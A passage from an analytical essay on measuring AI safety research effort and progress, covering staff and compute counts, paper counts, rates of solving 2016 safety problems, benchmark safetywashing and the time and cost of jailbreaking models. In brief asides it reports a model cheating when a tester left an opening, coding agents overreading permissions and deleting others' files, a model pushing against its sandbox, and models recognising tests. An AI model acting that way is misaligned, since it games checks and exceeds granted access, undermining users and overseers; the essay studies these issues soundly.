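The gap is even wider compared with the two- to threefold yearly growth in lab staff used in the software estimate. But that figure covers a few companies during a boom, while McAleese's covers a field with many small, stable university groups. A fair comparison needs the same kind of count on both sides, such as papers. Accepted safety papers at the conferences that *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, roughly doubling every year. That is faster than machine learning as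 a whole and any row in the table above.

Whether safety effort is growing faster or slower than capabilities effort depends on the proxy, but the counts give similar levels of safety effort. The 373 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at the four labs are 3.4 percent of all staff there.

### Money

Spending has two advantages over headcount. It gives a well-paid senior researcher more weight than a student, and it includes computers. But it needs a price index, as the spending series for the American economy did. If grants double while researchers' pay rises by half, the money buys only a third more research effort.

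Data on funding are limited. The wiki page *Field Building Analysis* puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at \$110 million to \$130 million in 2024. That figure covers only one year and comes from a separate overview of funders. Some of the money trains future researchers instead of paying for current research, so a production function should count that part in a later year. The page estimates that a training programme spends \$5,000 to \$40,000 for each person it moves into the field.

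Philanthropy may not be the largest source of funding. If each of the 373 people Glass.ai counted costs an employer \$500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total is \$187 million before compute, which is more than philanthropists gave. Using grants as the effort series would leave out all of this spending, as well as government spending. The UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, is the largest single entry on McAleese's technical list.

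### The compute share

Compute is the input about which least is known, and it could matter most. The spending weights that Cunningham and colleagues use for software, applied to safety staff $H$ and safety compute $C$, give

$$g_E = w_H\, g_H + w_C\, g_C \qquad\qquad w_H + w_C = 1$$

where each $g$ is a logarithmic growth rate. Applying this to safety takes two numbers that nobody outside the labs has, the share of their compute that goes to safety research and the trend in that share. Gan's 5 percent is an assumption, and so is the idea that it stays put.

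The next table assumes that safety staff grow by a third each year and that computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, as in the software estimates.

| Weight on compute | Effort growth if safety's share of compute is constant | If the share falls by a quarter each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| One-fifth | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| One-third | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Two-thirds | 2.4-fold | 2.0-fold |

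At a constant share, effort grows between 1.3-fold and 2.4-fold a year, depending on the weight given to compute. That choice makes a bigger difference than any of the disputes about who belongs on McAleese's list. The weight for software is two-thirds, but safety research probably deserves less, because more of it consists of thinking, reading model outputs and designing tests. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* reports one forecaster's scores for ten research areas on a scale of 1 to 10, where a high score means that labour rather than compute is the constraint. The five safety areas average 8.1 and the five capabilities areas 4.5, which supports a lower weight for safety. One-third seems a reasonable guess.

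Labs could settle this, since they track compute closely to control costs and plan training runs. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report how they divide their compute between pre-training, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI and serving customers. They rate the data as fairly easy to collect and highly sensitive, and suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals.

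Their categories would not give a safety share, because an experiment on a new architecture and an experiment on detecting deception would both be listed under experiments. The proposal needs one more column for safety research, and deciding what goes in it is difficult when research counts as both safety and capabilities work.

### Unequal researchers

A headcount, like a count of authors, gives every researcher equal weight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies publish the number and seniority of their researchers by team, along with some measure of how performance varies among them, such as salaries, compute budgets, code contributions or goals met. Human-resources departments already hold most of this information. The performance measures have obvious flaws, because a researcher can go a long time without visible results before a breakthrough.

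Pay is the simplest weight. A team with ten junior researchers on \$200,000 and one senior researcher on \$2 million has 11 people by headcount and the equivalent of 20 juniors by pay. If it hires ten more juniors, headcount rises by 91 percent and pay-weighted effort by 50 percent. A field that grows mainly by recruiting newcomers therefore appears to grow faster in McAleese's series than it would in a weighted one. However, pay is a poor guide to the value of safety research, because labs set salaries by what a person could earn doing capabilities work.

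The same question comes up for academics in neighbouring fields, and the answer depends on how much their work helps with alignment when alignment is not their aim. Some safety researchers think the core problems need people who are trying to solve them, and would give adjacent work almost no weight. Others point out that work on robustness or on how networks represent information often carries over whatever its purpose. If there are 3,000 such academics, counting each as a fifth of a dedicated researcher adds 600 and doubles McAleese's total, while counting each as a fiftieth adds 60.

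### When AI does some of the work

Headcount no longer measures all the labour that goes into research, because AI systems now write code, run experiments and read results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues treat a falling headcount as a possible sign of automation. A lab whose safety team shrinks from 100 to 80 may therefore be doing either more or less safety research than before.

One way to count AI labour is to convert compute into researcher-days. In the supplement to their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan, Winter and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On research tasks that take a person up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens per task on average. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researcher-days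 every day, uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction.

If a ten-thousandth of that capacity went to safety, it would equal 2,000 researchers, with a range of 200 to 20,000 given the stated uncertainty. The central figure is three times the whole technical field as McAleese counts it. But the calculation assumes a future AI that matches a human expert and costs no more to run than today's models. For current models it gives an upper bound, because a token is worth much less when a researcher has to find the model's mistakes. Also, 2,000 copies of one model are likely to have many of the same ideas.

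Even a small amount of AI labour soon makes up most of total research effort, because it grows so quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, which combines a tenfold rise in effective training compute with a 2.5-fold rise in the compute that runs the models. The world's supply of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent a year. If AI does 1 percent of safety research this year, human effort grows by 31 percent a year, and the two are interchangeable, then total effort grows by 55 percent in the first year and fivefold in the second. Measured by headcount, growth would be only 31 percent in each year.

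An estimate of $r$ that omits AI labour would be far too high, for the same reason as one that omits research from outside the field. True growth is probably slower than in this example, because people still choose the questions and check the answers, and those tasks would delay the rest.

### Asking the researchers

A second way to count AI labour is to measure how much it speeds people up. Among the 14 metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose, three would help with an effort series:

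- **Staff surveys.** Researchers report how many hours AI saves them on each kind of task, and companies compare teams. These are cheap, and the easiest way to see whether safety and pre-training staff gain equally.
- **Time records.** Software sorts a researcher's working day into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing what an AI produced. It would show work moving from people to machines, but it raises privacy problems.
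- **Capital share.** This is compute spending as a percentage of all research spending. It tends to rise as AI replaces labour, but it also rises when a lab does a bigger training run or chips get dearer.

Survey answers convert easily into effort. If someone who works 40 hours a week saves $h$ of them, the remaining hours do a full week's work, and the speed-up is

$$m = \frac{40}{40-h}$$

A safety researcher who saves 10 hours counts as 1.33 people, and a pre-training researcher who saves 20 hours counts as two. Teams of 100 would then count as 133 and 200 people, respectively. The formula assumes that researchers spend the saved time on equally useful work. Self-reported time savings can also be badly wrong. People stop reporting gains on tasks they no longer regard as theirs, and they may leave out new chores such as reading AI logs.

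Nobody yet publishes such a comparison between safety and capabilities teams. Trials in which AI systems do alignment research also provide evidence, though they measure results more than effort.

### Which side speeds up first

There are reasons to expect a smaller multiplier for safety research than for capabilities research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. The forecaster who rated the ten research areas also predicted that most capabilities areas would reach a tenfold speed-up from AI before safety does.

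The ratings cover seven factors, including how long the tasks are, how much original insight they need, how clearly a researcher can recognize success, and how likely a misaligned AI would be to sabotage the work. The forecaster averaged their own ratings with those of three AI models, giving their own more weight.

| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |
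| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Later training methods | 6.21 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Training efficiency | 7.09 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Tools and scaffolding for agents | 7.35 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI on work they could not check unaided. AI control means keeping an AI from doing harm even if it is misaligned. On the capabilities side, pre-training algorithms are the exception, because experiments on them need so much compute that extra labour adds little.

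The result depends heavily on the clear feedback factor. The forecaster gave it a weight of 2.5 out of 8.6, and capabilities areas average 7.5 on it against 3.4 for safety. Without it, the two overall averages are 6.0 and 5.9. Leaving out sabotage instead changes little, as the forecaster told a critic who thought sabotage might explain the result. If safety researchers found measures of progress as clear as those for training efficiency, most of the predicted lag would disappear.

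The same critic also objected that capabilities researchers have to test whether their systems are getting better, and once a system can do week-long tasks, a direct test takes a week. This would slow capabilities research just as AI became most useful to it, unless researchers find a quick test that predicts performance on long tasks. Much alignment work, by contrast, can go on with tasks of minutes or hours. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly. The scores also rank areas without showing how far apart in time they are, so a modeller can use them to order the two multipliers but not to estimate their size.

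### A series to use

Someone who needs an input series today could do worse than the following. All the ranges are judgments, based on the calculations above.

| Input | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff in 2025 | 900 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Growth in staff, 2020 to 2025 | 33 percent a year | 10 to 50 percent |
| Growth in staff and compute together | 1.8-fold a year | 1.3- to 2.5-fold |
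| Speed-up from AI tools in 2026 | none agreed | 1 to 4 times |

The estimate of 900 people uses McAleese's list with Glass.ai's figure for the labs. It is at the bottom of the range of about 900 to 1,200 implied by the reader's estimate of a 50 to 100 percent undercount, and it leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields. The combined growth rate gives compute a weight of one-third and assumes that safety's share of compute stays constant. The upper limit on the speed-up is the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, which is probably an overestimate.

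The first three rows suit a fit to data up to 2025. A modeller should not extend the staff trend into 2026, because from then on staff numbers need multiplying by the speed-up. If the speed-up went from none to its upper limit in one year, effort from labour alone would grow more than fivefold while headcount rose by a third.

Since $r$ is calculated by dividing by the growth of effort, any error in that growth rate causes a proportional error in $r$. Even with a perfect measure of safety progress, the range for staff growth would leave $r$ uncertain by a factor of about four, and so would the range for staff and compute together. The effort series also has to cover the same work as the output measure. If the output is how well models resist jailbreaks, the count should include the company security teams that McAleese left out and exclude most of the theorists he included.

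## Counting papers and solved problems

The formula for $r$ also needs a measure of what research effort produced. Two simple measures are the number of papers safety researchers publish and the number of open problems they solve. Papers are plentiful, but counting them mostly measures effort a second time. Solved problems are closer to what a race model needs, but there are very few of them, and nobody in the field is responsible for deciding when one is solved.

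### What counts as a safety paper

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, has the widest count. It counts about 45,000 articles on AI safety published between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research. Annual output rose 312 percent over the period, or 33 percent a year. The newest count, in *Whose Safety?*, covers main-track papers at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. It includes only 2,182 safety papers, but the number published roughly doubled every year.

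The two counts differ partly because ETO covers far more than ten conferences, and partly because they define safety differently. ETO counts any work on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on fair credit scoring and on cars that cope with noisy sensors. ETO leaves out research agendas, polls of researchers and most work on privacy, and it tends to leave out papers whose main contribution is a new way of framing a problem. *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, uses the narrower definition behind the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies, which covers aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems. It classes research on the robustness of narrower systems separately.

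Both teams used software to identify safety papers. ETO's colleagues at Georgetown labelled a sample by hand, revising the definition as they went. ETO's team then wrote simple rules, based on features such as keywords and publication year, and kept those that were right at least 74 percent of the time when they flagged a paper. It used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of papers, then trained a classifier on those labels. Silva and Oduro instead gave a language model their definitions and each paper's title and abstract. The first pass kept 3,172 possible safety papers. In the second, the model judged how central safety was to each paper, and Silva and Oduro dropped the 990 where it was a side note.

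That second judgment is shaky. Another AI model agreed with it on 85 percent of papers, but since most candidates pass, much of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.46. When one of the researchers settled 34 of the disagreements by hand, he or she sided with the study's own model in 29.

Other counts start from keywords or citations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then a language model, to filter papers. It kept 6,442, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and ended up with a database of nearly 4,000. The trader admits that this method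 biases the database towards the initial papers.

The estimate of $r$ depends heavily on which papers are counted. If safety staff and compute together grow 1.8-fold a year, the conference papers give an $r$ of about 1.2 and ETO's articles give about 0.5. The counts cover slightly different years, but most of the difference comes from what each team included.

### One series, two roles

Software studies such as Erdil and colleagues' use papers to measure effort and saved computation to measure output. Alignment has no equivalent of saved computation, and using papers to measure output instead could be misleading. Economists have used patents as an input in some studies and an output in others, and Erdil and colleagues warn that a change in patent law can change the number of patents even when research hasn't changed.

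If the same series serves as both, the answer is fixed in advance. Suppose each researcher writes $k$ papers a year, and a modeller lets $A$ be the total number of papers so far. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kE \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\ln A}{dt} = k\,A^{-1}E$$

This is the research production function with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, so $r$ is exactly 1 whether the papers solved alignment or were all worthless.

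A modeller can avoid this by measuring effort with other data. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), for example, measures the input as the number of people in occupations relevant to AI research. But $r$ would then depend on how many papers each person publishes. Dividing the conference papers by the staff on McAleese's list gives 0.2 papers per person in 2020 and 2.1 in 2025. People who aren't on the list probably wrote most of the new papers, since safety researchers are unlikely to have become ten times as productive in five years. Some of these people probably also began to apply the label "safety research" to work they would have done anyway.

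The mix of topics is also a problem. In Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72 percent of safety papers. Control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk account for 28 of the 2,182 papers. Interpretability may do more to prevent a takeover than all 28, but the count doesn't measure that. The former trader who built the Claude database thinks most of its papers are not substantive and that academics write them mainly to build careers.

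### Weighting by citations

The usual remedy is to weight papers by citations. In ETO's *AI safety* tables, which cover 2019 to 2024, articles with American authors averaged 48 citations and grew 66 percent in number, while those with Indian authors averaged 13 citations and grew 1,481 percent. This rough comparison suggests that weighting by citations would slow the growth of the series.

If article output in each of the ten leading countries grew at a steady rate, their combined output grew 21 percent a year. Weighting each article by its country's average citations lowers that to 19 percent. Part of this small difference arises because countries that grew quickly have newer papers, which have had less time to collect citations.

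Weighting papers by citations can show which of a year's papers other researchers found useful, but it can't show that one year achieved more than another. Suppose every safety paper cites ten safety papers from the year before. Each year's weighted count is then ten times the next year's raw count, whatever the papers contain.

Citations from outside the field aren't subject to this arithmetic, but they tend to go to work that also advances AI capabilities. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) chose four papers with more than 1,000 citations each as the field's canon. All four concern learning from human preferences or training language models as assistants, a line of work that Forethought lists among the biggest advances in AI software. They then ranked the papers citing these four by citation count, which they call a weak proxy for quality,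 and analysed 94 of them. Most of the 94 are about aligning AI with human values but never define "values". A citation-weighted series would give all this work a lot of credit, some of it for making AI more useful rather than safer.

### How long problems stay open

Counting solved problems avoids much of this, since a field can publish any number of papers without solving anything. The procedure starts with a list of open problems that someone published on a known date. The coder writes down a rule for "solved", applies it to each problem as things stand today, and works out the rate. If each problem has the same constant chance $h$ of being solved per year, the share still open after $T$ years is $e^{-hT}$, so

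$$h = -\frac{\ln(\text{share still open})}{T}$$

and half the problems fall in $\ln 2 / h$ years.

There is a precedent in mathematics. In 2014, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and, if it had been settled, when. The group updated the list in 2020 (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). Because the conjectures had very different ages, the group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It updates the estimated share of conjectures still open at each age when one was settled. If 50 conjectures were still open at age 40 and one was settled at that age, the share is multiplied by 49/50. A conjecture that is 30 years old and still open today is included in every step up to age 30 and then leaves the calculation, so it counts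 as neither a success nor a permanent failure.

The fitted half-life is 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. At that rate, an open conjecture has a 6 percent chance of being solved in a given decade. But people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimate too short, and conjectures may be famous because they are hard, which would make it too long. The last hundred years of the curve could also easily be wrong, because they rest on only a few data points from the oldest conjectures. Bergal suggests using the result as a starting point for theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematics.

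Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, and in 2023 the British mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. This list is better than Wikipedia's because one person posed all the problems, including obscure ones, so fame distorts it less. By August 2026, it had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

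Even here, the rate is hard to measure. Thomas Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had noticed. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Counting all 13 as new solutions would have overstated the team's output more than threefold.

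The rate is also no longer constant. Amateurs with chatbots now solve Erdős problems, and a second DeepMind team solved nine of 353 for a few hundred dollars a problem. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen, has stopped trying because AI can do it. Fitting one constant rate to the whole period would mix a few decades of human work with a year of cheap AI labour. The same would happen with an alignment list that ran through 2026.

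### Five problems from 2016

The obvious list of alignment problems is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. It describes five problems and illustrates them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The table codes each problem as of October 2026 under two rules.

- **Strict:** the most capable AI systems in use no longer have the problem, even when someone tries to provoke it, and a group independent of the developer has confirmed this.
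- **Loose:** developers routinely use a published method that handles the problem as the 2016 paper posed it, even if harder versions remain.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | knock over a vase because that is the fastest route | open | open |
| Reward hacking | cover up a mess instead of cleaning it | open | open |
| Scalable oversight | throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object | open | solved |
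| Safe exploration | try a wet mop on an electrical socket | open | solved |
| Distributional shift | use office habits on a factory floor | open | open |

Side effects remain an unsolved problem because OpenAI's coding agents still read their permissions too broadly when pushing to finish a task. For example, an agent might delete a colleague's files to complete its own work. Reward hacking is clearly unsolved, since Claude Fable 5.2 still cheated when a tester left it an opportunity. Distributional shift also counts as unsolved because Hsu and Arnesen found that models behave differently in a test and in similar real work.

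The two problems counted as solved are more debatable. In 2016, scalable oversight meant training a system when people can check only a little of what it does. Learning from human preferences, the subject of the oldest of Smart and colleagues' four canonical papers, does this by training a second model to predict people's judgments. For safe exploration, developers let agents make mistakes in simulations and sandboxes, one of the remedies the 2016 paper proposed. Under the strict rule, neither problem is solved, because the preference method doesn't help when people can't judge the work at all, and OpenAI's persistent model pushed against the limits of its sandbox.

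A more generous coder might count a problem as solved if today's language models could handle the robot example for it. These models can recognize that vases break, that phones have owners, that water is dangerous near sockets, and that factories differ from offices. By that standard, four of the five problems are solved and only reward hacking remains. The next table converts each count into a yearly rate over the 10.3 years since the paper came out.

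| Problems coded as solved | Chance of solution per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict) | 0 | none |
| 1 | 2.2 percent | 32 years |
| 2 (loose) | 5.0 percent | 14 years |
| 4 (generous) | 15.6 percent | 4.4 years |

The estimate ranges from zero to 15.6 percent a year, although every row uses the same evidence. The small number of problems adds more uncertainty. Even if everyone agreed that two of the five were solved, the 95 percent interval for the rate would run from 0.5 to 19 percent a year. The strict count, in which all five are open, is compatible with the 0.6 percent a year of Bergal's conjectures. It is also compatible with 5.8 percent a year, since at that rate there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that none had been solved by today.

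Estimating $r$ from these counts is harder still. Under the strict rule, the count stays at zero, so it has no growth rate and gives no $r$. The strict rule may also be impossible to satisfy, since no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose system never does something. Under the loose rule, the count of solved problems has arguably doubled once, from one to two, which is too little data to fit a curve.

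### Nobody to say it is solved

Referees, and increasingly software, check mathematical proofs. In January 2026, two young amateurs used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an Erdős problem and a program called Aristotle to verify the proof's logic. When OpenAI announced in May that its model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, nine leading mathematicians commented on whether the proof was correct and how much it mattered. AI-written papers are straining this system. Thomas Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post ones of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. But mathematicians agree on what a proof is, and someone can eventually check it.

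Alignment research has no such arbiter. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined the evidence offered in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The upper end of the 95 percent interval for the true share of papers that do is 27.8 percent, so Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common.

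That is probably right, but the pilot is weaker support for it than it looks. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is still under way. The test is also biased towards zero, because a paper can't cite a replication carried out after it appears. Checking whether later papers had replicated each claim would be fairer. In Silva and Oduro's much larger sample, only 0.4 percent of safety papers used an audit as evidence. This supports the same conclusion, though it measures something slightly different.

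In the pilot, only four of the ten papers reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red-teaming or robustness, where attacking the system is the point. The other six were about human feedback or interpretability. A coder applying the strict rule therefore can't rely on the papers that claim to have solved a problem, because most of them don't report the evidence the rule requires. But nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly, so a coder could at least see how far their claims extend.

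Navaie proposes that any major safety claim should have at least one hostile replication by an independent team. If funders or conferences adopted this, a problem could count as solved once its best solution had survived such a replication. Otherwise, two coders could work separately from a written rule, as in Navaie's scoring of eight alignment papers for good practice, where agreement between coders was high (kappa 0.79). But coders would find it harder to agree on whether anyone has solved reward hacking than on whether a paper released its code.

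### Unequal problems and changing lists

A count treats every problem as equal, but easy ones tend to be solved first. Suppose a list has 100 problems, half with a 20 percent chance of being solved each year and half with a 1 percent chance. In the first year, about 10.5 percent of the list is solved. Ten years later, most of the easy problems are gone and about 3 percent of the remaining ones are solved each year, although no individual problem has become harder and the researchers are no less able. Fitting a production function to these counts would attribute the decline to $\beta$, ideas getting harder to find. That is reasonable if the list has the same mix of easy and hard problems as the field. Otherwise, the estimate of $\beta$ mostly reflects which problems the compiler chose to include.

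Erdős attached prizes to many of his problems, from \$10 or \$25 up to thousands of dollars for those he considered important or difficult, so counting prize money instead of problems would partly correct for the differences between them. Researchers could agree on weights for alignment problems too, as long as they did it before anyone solved them, because a problem looks easier once it is solved. For a race model, each problem's weight should be its share of the hazard, and nobody knows these shares. If reward hacking accounts for most of the danger and is still unsolved, most of the danger would remain even if the generous coder is right that four of the five problems are solved.

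The meaning of a problem can also change. Scalable oversight began as a way to use less human feedback and now usually means supervising AI on work that people couldn't check unaided. It counts as solved under the loose rule because that rule uses the problem's 2016 wording. Of the five problems, only scalable oversight still has its own category among the 19 safety topics that Silva and Oduro used. Distributional shift in ordinary systems no longer counts as safety research under their rules, although it does under ETO's. Erdős's problems present a milder version of this difficulty, because he sometimes stated them ambiguously and Thomas Bloom had to choose the most sensible reading before anyone could solve them.

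A careful coder would keep the original wording and enter the new version as a separate problem with its own starting date. A problem that researchers have dropped can leave the calculation on the day they dropped it, like a conjecture still open in Bergal's data. This is valid only if they dropped it for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. If they gave up because they were stuck, removing it makes the list look easier than it was. Safe exploration might count as dropped rather than solved, because developers mostly avoided it by training language models on existing text. Treating it as dropped leaves one solved problem out of four, and the loose rate falls from 5.0 to 2.8 percent a year.

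No rule of this kind can account for problems that appear later. Prompt injection and models that recognise tests are not on the 2016 list, so researchers could solve all five of its problems while the danger grew. Adding new problems to the list helps, but then the number of open problems depends on how hard people look for them.

Someone could start a better list now, with perhaps 50 problems in fixed wording, agreed weights, two independent coders and a replication requirement. It would cost little compared with almost anything else a lab does. But at the loose rate of 5 percent a year, researchers would solve only three or four of the 50 during an 18-month takeoff.

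## Measuring progress by testing models

Testing whether an AI model behaves better is closer to what a race model needs than counting papers, which measures how busy a field is. But test results seldom come with a record of the research effort behind them. The table compares the five kinds of result that a modeller could use.

| Measure | What stays fixed | Series so far | Effort recorded? | How it could mislead |
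|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | questions and scoring rule | a few years | no | general capability raises the score |
| Time needed to break a model's safeguards | type of harmful request | two systems, six months apart | no | depends on which developer and which request |
| Misbehaviour rates in developers' reports | old tasks, if the developer replays them | one or two model generations | no | tests change, and models may recognise them |
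| Success of a weak overseer against a stronger AI | the gap in ability | none over time | no | games may not resemble real supervision |
| Controlled research trials | model, budget and score | hours to a week | yes | may reward applying old findings |

### Benchmarks without a common unit

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so in principle it supplies the steady target that the software method needs. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, 57 of them in 2023. But tracking progress over time also requires developers to run the same test on every new model, and the catalogue places only seven of the 195 in its tier for tests that are community standards or widely cited.

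Results from different benchmarks can't fill the gaps, because the same name often covers different measurements. Three benchmarks report a "safety score", but one measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, another averages several aspects of personal safety, and the third weights medical harms. Attack success rates are also defined differently, since some benchmarks count every successful attack and others count only distinct strategies.

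Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed, 30 using one strategy and 10 using three others. Blocking the most common strategy cuts the number of successful attacks from 40 to 10, which is two halvings. It cuts the number of successful strategies only from four to three, which is about 0.4 of a halving.

A score can also rise because a model refuses more, so a series based on refusals alone would credit a developer whose model refused everything. NESSiE, one of the catalogued benchmarks, guards against this by giving credit only when a model both withholds what it should and shares what the user is entitled to see.

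Solanke also classes 137 of the benchmarks' code repositories and 96 of their datasets as stale. A stale benchmark can still be useful to a modeller, because a test that nobody edits stays the same from year to year. But if old code stops running, or a company withdraws the AI model that graded the answers, nobody can add the next year's result to the series. Solanke gives examples of clashing definitions, and the catalogue doesn't yet count how often they clash.

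### Taking out the capability trend

Even a benchmark that everyone runs in the same way may mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models. They gave each model a capability score based on its results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score is the weighted average on which the models differed most, found by principal component analysis, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation in results. They then correlated the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100 percent means the same order and minus 100 percent means the reverse.

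| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, used in scalable oversight research | 89 percent |
| ETHICS | moral judgment in everyday situations | 82 percent |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81 percent |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79 percent |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of different groups | 33 percent |
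| MACHIAVELLI | conduct in text-adventure games | −50 percent |
| Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's view | −67 percent |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and the first four safety benchmarks in the table correlated with capability at least that strongly. A lab could raise those safety scores by training a bigger model and call the result safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The last two benchmarks in the table can instead hide safety progress. More capable models were more sycophantic, so good safety research could offset that increase and leave the sycophancy score flat.

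The models in the study are now old, and the correlations may have changed since. The method for removing the trend has not. A modeller can fit

$$s_i = a + b\,c_i + \gamma\,t_i + e_i$$

to a large set of models, where $s_i$ is the safety score of model $i$, $c_i$ its capability score, $t_i$ its release date and $e_i$ whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The slope $b$ is the safety score that comes free with each point of capability. The yearly gain among equally capable models is $\gamma$, which is the part that safety researchers could claim.

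For example, suppose one model passes half of a test and its successor, three points higher on capability, passes 70 percent. The failure rate has fallen from 50 to 30 percent, or 0.74 halvings. If $b$ is 5, capability accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points, so capability alone would have lowered the failure rate to 35 percent. The remaining drop, from 35 to 30 percent, is 0.22 halvings. If safety effort grew 1.8-fold in the meantime, adjusting for capability lowers $r$ from 0.87 to 0.26.

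The subtraction has two weaknesses. First, capability rises steadily with time, so the data can barely separate $b$ from $\gamma$, just as steady growth makes $\lambda$ and $\beta$ hard to estimate. By the rule of thumb that Erdil and colleagues used, 26 models with a correlation of 0.9 between capability and release date provide about as much information as five with no correlation. Second, the labs with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. If so, $b$ includes some of the effect of their safety work, and the subtraction removes too much.

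A race model should still include the safety gains that come with greater capability, since they make the next AI model safer. But it should count them as part of capability's effect on the hazard, not as returns to safety research. There doesn't seem to be a published series of safety measurements with the capability trend removed.

### Hours to break the safeguards

Resistance to misuse seems to depend much less on capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' results in a public attack competition with their scores on a graduate-level science test. The test scores explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$).

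The Institute also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time to find one for biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. That is about 5.4 doublings, or one every five weeks. The series measures only how long safeguards delay a jailbreak, because the experts have broken every system they have tested.

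Two systems are too few to show a trend, and the size of the jump depends heavily on which two are compared. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the latest models from different developers took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours to break. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Someone who compared a well-defended earlier system with a weakly defended later one would conclude that safeguards had got worse.

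Davies credits the gains to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations, rather than to smarter models. This makes the series more promising as a measure of safety research than most benchmarks, but the companies haven't said how much they invested. If spending on these safeguards rose tenfold between the two systems, $r$ is about 1.6, and if it rose a hundredfold, $r$ is 0.8. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says attackers respond to each advance with more sophisticated methods. If the testers have improved, the hours understate how much the defences have improved.

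How much the extra hours reduce the danger depends on the attackers. If half the remaining attackers give up each time an attack takes twice as long, the jump to seven hours halves the danger from misuse 5.4 times. If the danger comes from a well-funded group willing to spend a month, the jump removes almost none of it. Neither estimate covers a takeover by the AI itself, which is the catastrophe in Gan's model.

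A newer comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much money, rather than how many expert hours, an attacker would need to jailbreak each of four models reliably under identical conditions. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated \$14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. Dollars are a better unit than expert hours for tracking progress over a long period, because AI systems may do more of the attacking in future. But the comparison covers a single date, and for the two strongest models it gives only a lower limit on the cost.

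### Failure rates from one model to the next

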